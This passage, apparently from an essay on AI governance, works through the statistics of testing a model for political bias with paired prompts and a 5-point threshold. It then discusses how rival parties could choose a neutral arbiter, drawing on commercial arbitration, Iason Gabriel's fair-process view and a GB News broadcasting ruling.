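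The five runs of a pair will resemble one another, so 1,000 comparisons contain less information than 1,000 different pairs would. Suppose an analysis of the repeats shows that they are worth about 500 independent comparisons. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares in which each side received the better answer and n is the effective number of comparisons, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 + 0.08 - 0.10^2}{500}} \approx 0.044$$

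The margin is 4.4 points either way, so the plausible range for the lean is 5.6 to 14.4 points. The whole range is above 5, so the arbiter finds a breach. If the five runs had been so alike that only the 200 different pairs counted, the margin would have been 6.9 points. The range would then have started at 3.1, below 5, and the arbiter would have needed more pairs to decide.

The finding applies to this version of the model, this topic, and people who ask in roughly these ways. It does not show that any particular user received a biased answer. The developer would have to reduce the lean and pass a test with new pairs.

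The margin of error covers only sampling, not whether the pairs were fair, the raters were competent, or 5 points was the right threshold. With a threshold of 10 points, the same results would not have been a breach.

### Who chooses the arbiter?

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the raters and the arbiter. If that person favours one side, the ruling may too, so the parties need a neutral way to choose that person. They can then disagree about what makes that method neutral, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. The FCC has a similar problem because the president chooses its commissioners.

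One answer is that rivals can agree on a process without agreeing on outcomes. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that AI developers should look for principles that "are widely held to be fair" instead of trying to find the true moral theory. On this view, a fair process gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept its results even when they dislike them.

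In commercial arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Neither party has to believe that the other's choice is neutral. The same method could settle a dispute about a model's bias, with a conservative and a liberal organisation each naming one member of a panel. The organisations would have to agree on the threshold for bias before seeing any results, while neither knew which side a strict threshold would help.

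This does not remove the regress completely. Someone still has to decide that the dispute has two sides and choose which organisations represent them, and people who belong to neither side may find the process unfair. Two parties can also agree on something false, so the process should settle how a model treats contested values, not factual questions such as whether the climate is warming.

GB News's experience suggests that a side can lose and still accept the process. After losing the Sunak case, the channel planned to bring the format back within the rules. But GB News needs a licence to broadcast, while an AI developer could stop cooperating with a voluntary arbiter after an unwelcome ruling. A developer that wanted people to trust the process would have to bind itself beforehand, for example by promising in its contracts to correct any breach the arbiter found.
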